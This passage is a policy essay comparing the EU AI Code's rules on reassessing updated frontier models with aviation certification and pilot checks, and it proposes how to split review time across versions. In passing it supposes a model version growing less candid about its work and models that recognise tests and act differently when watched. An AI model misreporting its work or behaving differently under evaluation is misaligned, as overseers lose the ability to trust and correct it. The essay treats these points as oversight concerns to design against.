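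Under the Code, a developer must update its assessment if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident and better methods of testing. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse parts of the old one that still apply. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The developer judges whether a change is material, and the Code gives no numerical threshold.

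Some models qualify for a reduced assessment because they are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The developer must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question;
- it scores no higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
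- the developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The developer applies these conditions to each risk separately, so a model could qualify on the risk of biological weapons but not on cyberattacks. Where the model qualifies, the developer does not have to use independent evaluators before release or give outsiders free access for testing afterwards. The developer must still run its own tests and justify its claim to the EU's AI Office.

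Exempting a smaller or weaker model from outside evaluation is a sensible way to save scarce expert time. A new flagship that is clearly better at finding software flaws should not be exempt from evaluation of its cyberattack risk. The harder case is a series of models that each improve slightly. Suppose a developer treats a gain of two percentage points as negligible and compares each version with the one before. After ten versions, the score could be 20 points higher without any outside evaluation.

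The Code appears to prevent this, but not explicitly. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. A model that skipped independent evaluation arguably has not completed the full assessment, so it could not serve as the reference for the next model. But a developer could reply that it had completed everything the Code required for that model. The AI Office could settle this by stating that every new model must be compared with one that outsiders have evaluated, much as aviation regulators want to compare each aircraft with a fixed design.

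The benchmark condition is also better at detecting new abilities than worse behaviour. A quick benchmark might not reveal, for example, that GPT-6.2 Astra was less candid in reporting on its work than GPT-6 Astra. The developer has to consider such differences only if it knows about them, and the reduced assessment excludes the outsiders who might have found those the developer missed.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, a model could be two generations old by then. The developer must act sooner if it has reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

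The Code requires developers to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten. The FAA allows 24 hours to report the failures on its list.

### Machine learning inside aircraft

Aviation regulators face the same problem with machine learning in aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned system finishes training before approval and stays fixed in service. The manufacturer can use flight data to train a better version, but must show that each new version is safe before installing it.

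A learning system keeps changing in service, so nobody can approve each version. The manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe, or build safety checks into the system's operation. The FAA thinks these systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for continuous monitoring or repeated certification. It treats them as a lower-priority research topic. For learned systems in the most critical roles, it thought regulators and industry might agree on methods within three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

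Most frontier models are updated frequently, but they count as learned systems because their weights stay fixed between updates. However, an AI agent that saves notes and reads them in later tasks can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. Assessing such an agent would require either long runs in which it accumulates notes or limits on what it may save.

The FAA expects that having to assure each update will limit how often manufacturers can make updates. In AI, the release date often limits testing instead, as it did when SecureBio tested Astra.

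European guidance is somewhat more detailed but also unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a "W-shaped" process, which adds checks on data, training and the trained model to the usual steps for aircraft systems. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) still describes regulators' guidance as fragmented and exploratory. It also finds that practical advice on systems already in service is vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

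The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been slow too. It had hoped to have a means of compliance ready by autumn 2022, but in July 2024 the FAA's timetable still had no date for the standard.

Approved uses of machine learning in aviation are narrow. The FAA's main example is ACAS X, a collision avoidance system whose designers used machine learning to develop the risk models behind its advice to pilots. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that AI already supports many airline operations but does not yet fly the aircraft. It predicts that manufacturers will first seek approval for tasks that engineers can check thoroughly. Because the industry approves machine learning one narrow task at a time, it has no ready-made method for assessing a general-purpose model.

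### Examining AI as pilots are examined

Mark Roboff, then chairman of the SAE committee, suggested a different model in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, based on how pilots are examined. Examiners require training and then watch the pilot fly, without studying the neurons in the pilot's brain. Roboff compared ground school to the data used to train an AI system, and the check flight to tests in a simulator. Under this model, regulators could approve a neural network without fully understanding how it works.

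The idea resembles Stoica's comparison between AI and people, and it appeals for the same reason, which is that society already trusts people whose minds nobody can inspect. But a check flight of only a few hours is useful because examiners already know a great deal about people. A pilot who lands well in a crosswind will almost certainly recognise a runway with an unusual pattern of shadows. A neural network might not, so its test would have to cover many situations that no examiner would think to test a person on.

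Pilots are also subject to safeguards beyond the flight with an examiner. An airline pilot in the United States usually needs 1,500 hours of flying to qualify, and normally works beside another pilot who can catch mistakes. Different pilots tend to make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one AI system could all fail in the same situation.

The FAA's AI roadmap tells staff to treat AI as an algorithm or computer rather than as a person, partly because its malfunctions differ from human errors and partly because it cannot be held responsible. If an AI system were approved like a pilot, by passing a check flight, and later failed, the manufacturer might try to blame the AI as the "pilot". The FAA wants the designer to remain responsible throughout.

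Pilot licensing is a better guide to timing. US airline captains must pass a check or complete simulator training every six months, however experienced they are. Airlines also monitor flight data between checks, which can reveal habits that a pilot corrects when an examiner is watching. AI models that can recognise tests need similar monitoring in ordinary use.

### How to divide the time

A long first assessment followed by checks of changes would be thorough and keep up with releases if reviewers could tell which old results still applied. A long assessment of every version might not finish before the developer replaced the model, and repeated short reviews might leave out the same slow tests each time.

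Suppose a developer releases five versions a year. Five 30-day reviews would take 150 days. In the same time, reviewers could spend 90 days on the first version and 15 on each of the other four. The 90-day review would leave time for trials with human participants, long runs by agents, and a close look at how the developer trains and monitors its models. Much of what reviewers learned about the developer would remain useful for later versions. To avoid delaying the first release by three months, reviewers would have to start during training or internal use.

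The later checks should depend on what has changed. A rough division might be:

| Change | Results that may still apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New filter or other safeguard | Tests of the model's abilities with safeguards off | Attempts to get past the safeguards |
| New instructions | Tests of the model's full abilities | Conduct under the new instructions |
| New tool or wider access | Tests that did not depend on tools | Abilities with the tool, and whether the model stays within its authority |
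| Further training | Slow human trials, if related abilities have not improved | All automated tests, and the alignment audit |
| New base model | Findings about the developer's methods and staff | Everything about the model |

Further training needs the widest retesting because its effects are hard to predict. Most automated tests take little effort to repeat, unlike flight tests, so a 15-day check could cover more of a changed model than engineers would normally re-examine on a changed aircraft. The check would still be too short for a fault that takes months to appear or be understood, so a serious warning sign should trigger another long assessment.

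Reviewers should also compare each version with the last one that had a long assessment, and repeat that assessment once the differences add up to a set limit. Assessments would need an expiry date too, because people can discover new ways to draw dangerous abilities out of an unchanged model. An aircraft's strength, by contrast, does not depend on what engineers have learned since its certification. Making assessments valid for six months would match the Code's schedule for updating reports, though nobody has shown that this is the right interval.

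This approach would give developers a strong reason to describe large changes as small ones, as Boeing did with MCAS. Reviewers could reduce the temptation by running the automated tests themselves on every version and by examining a random sample of the changes the developer called minor.
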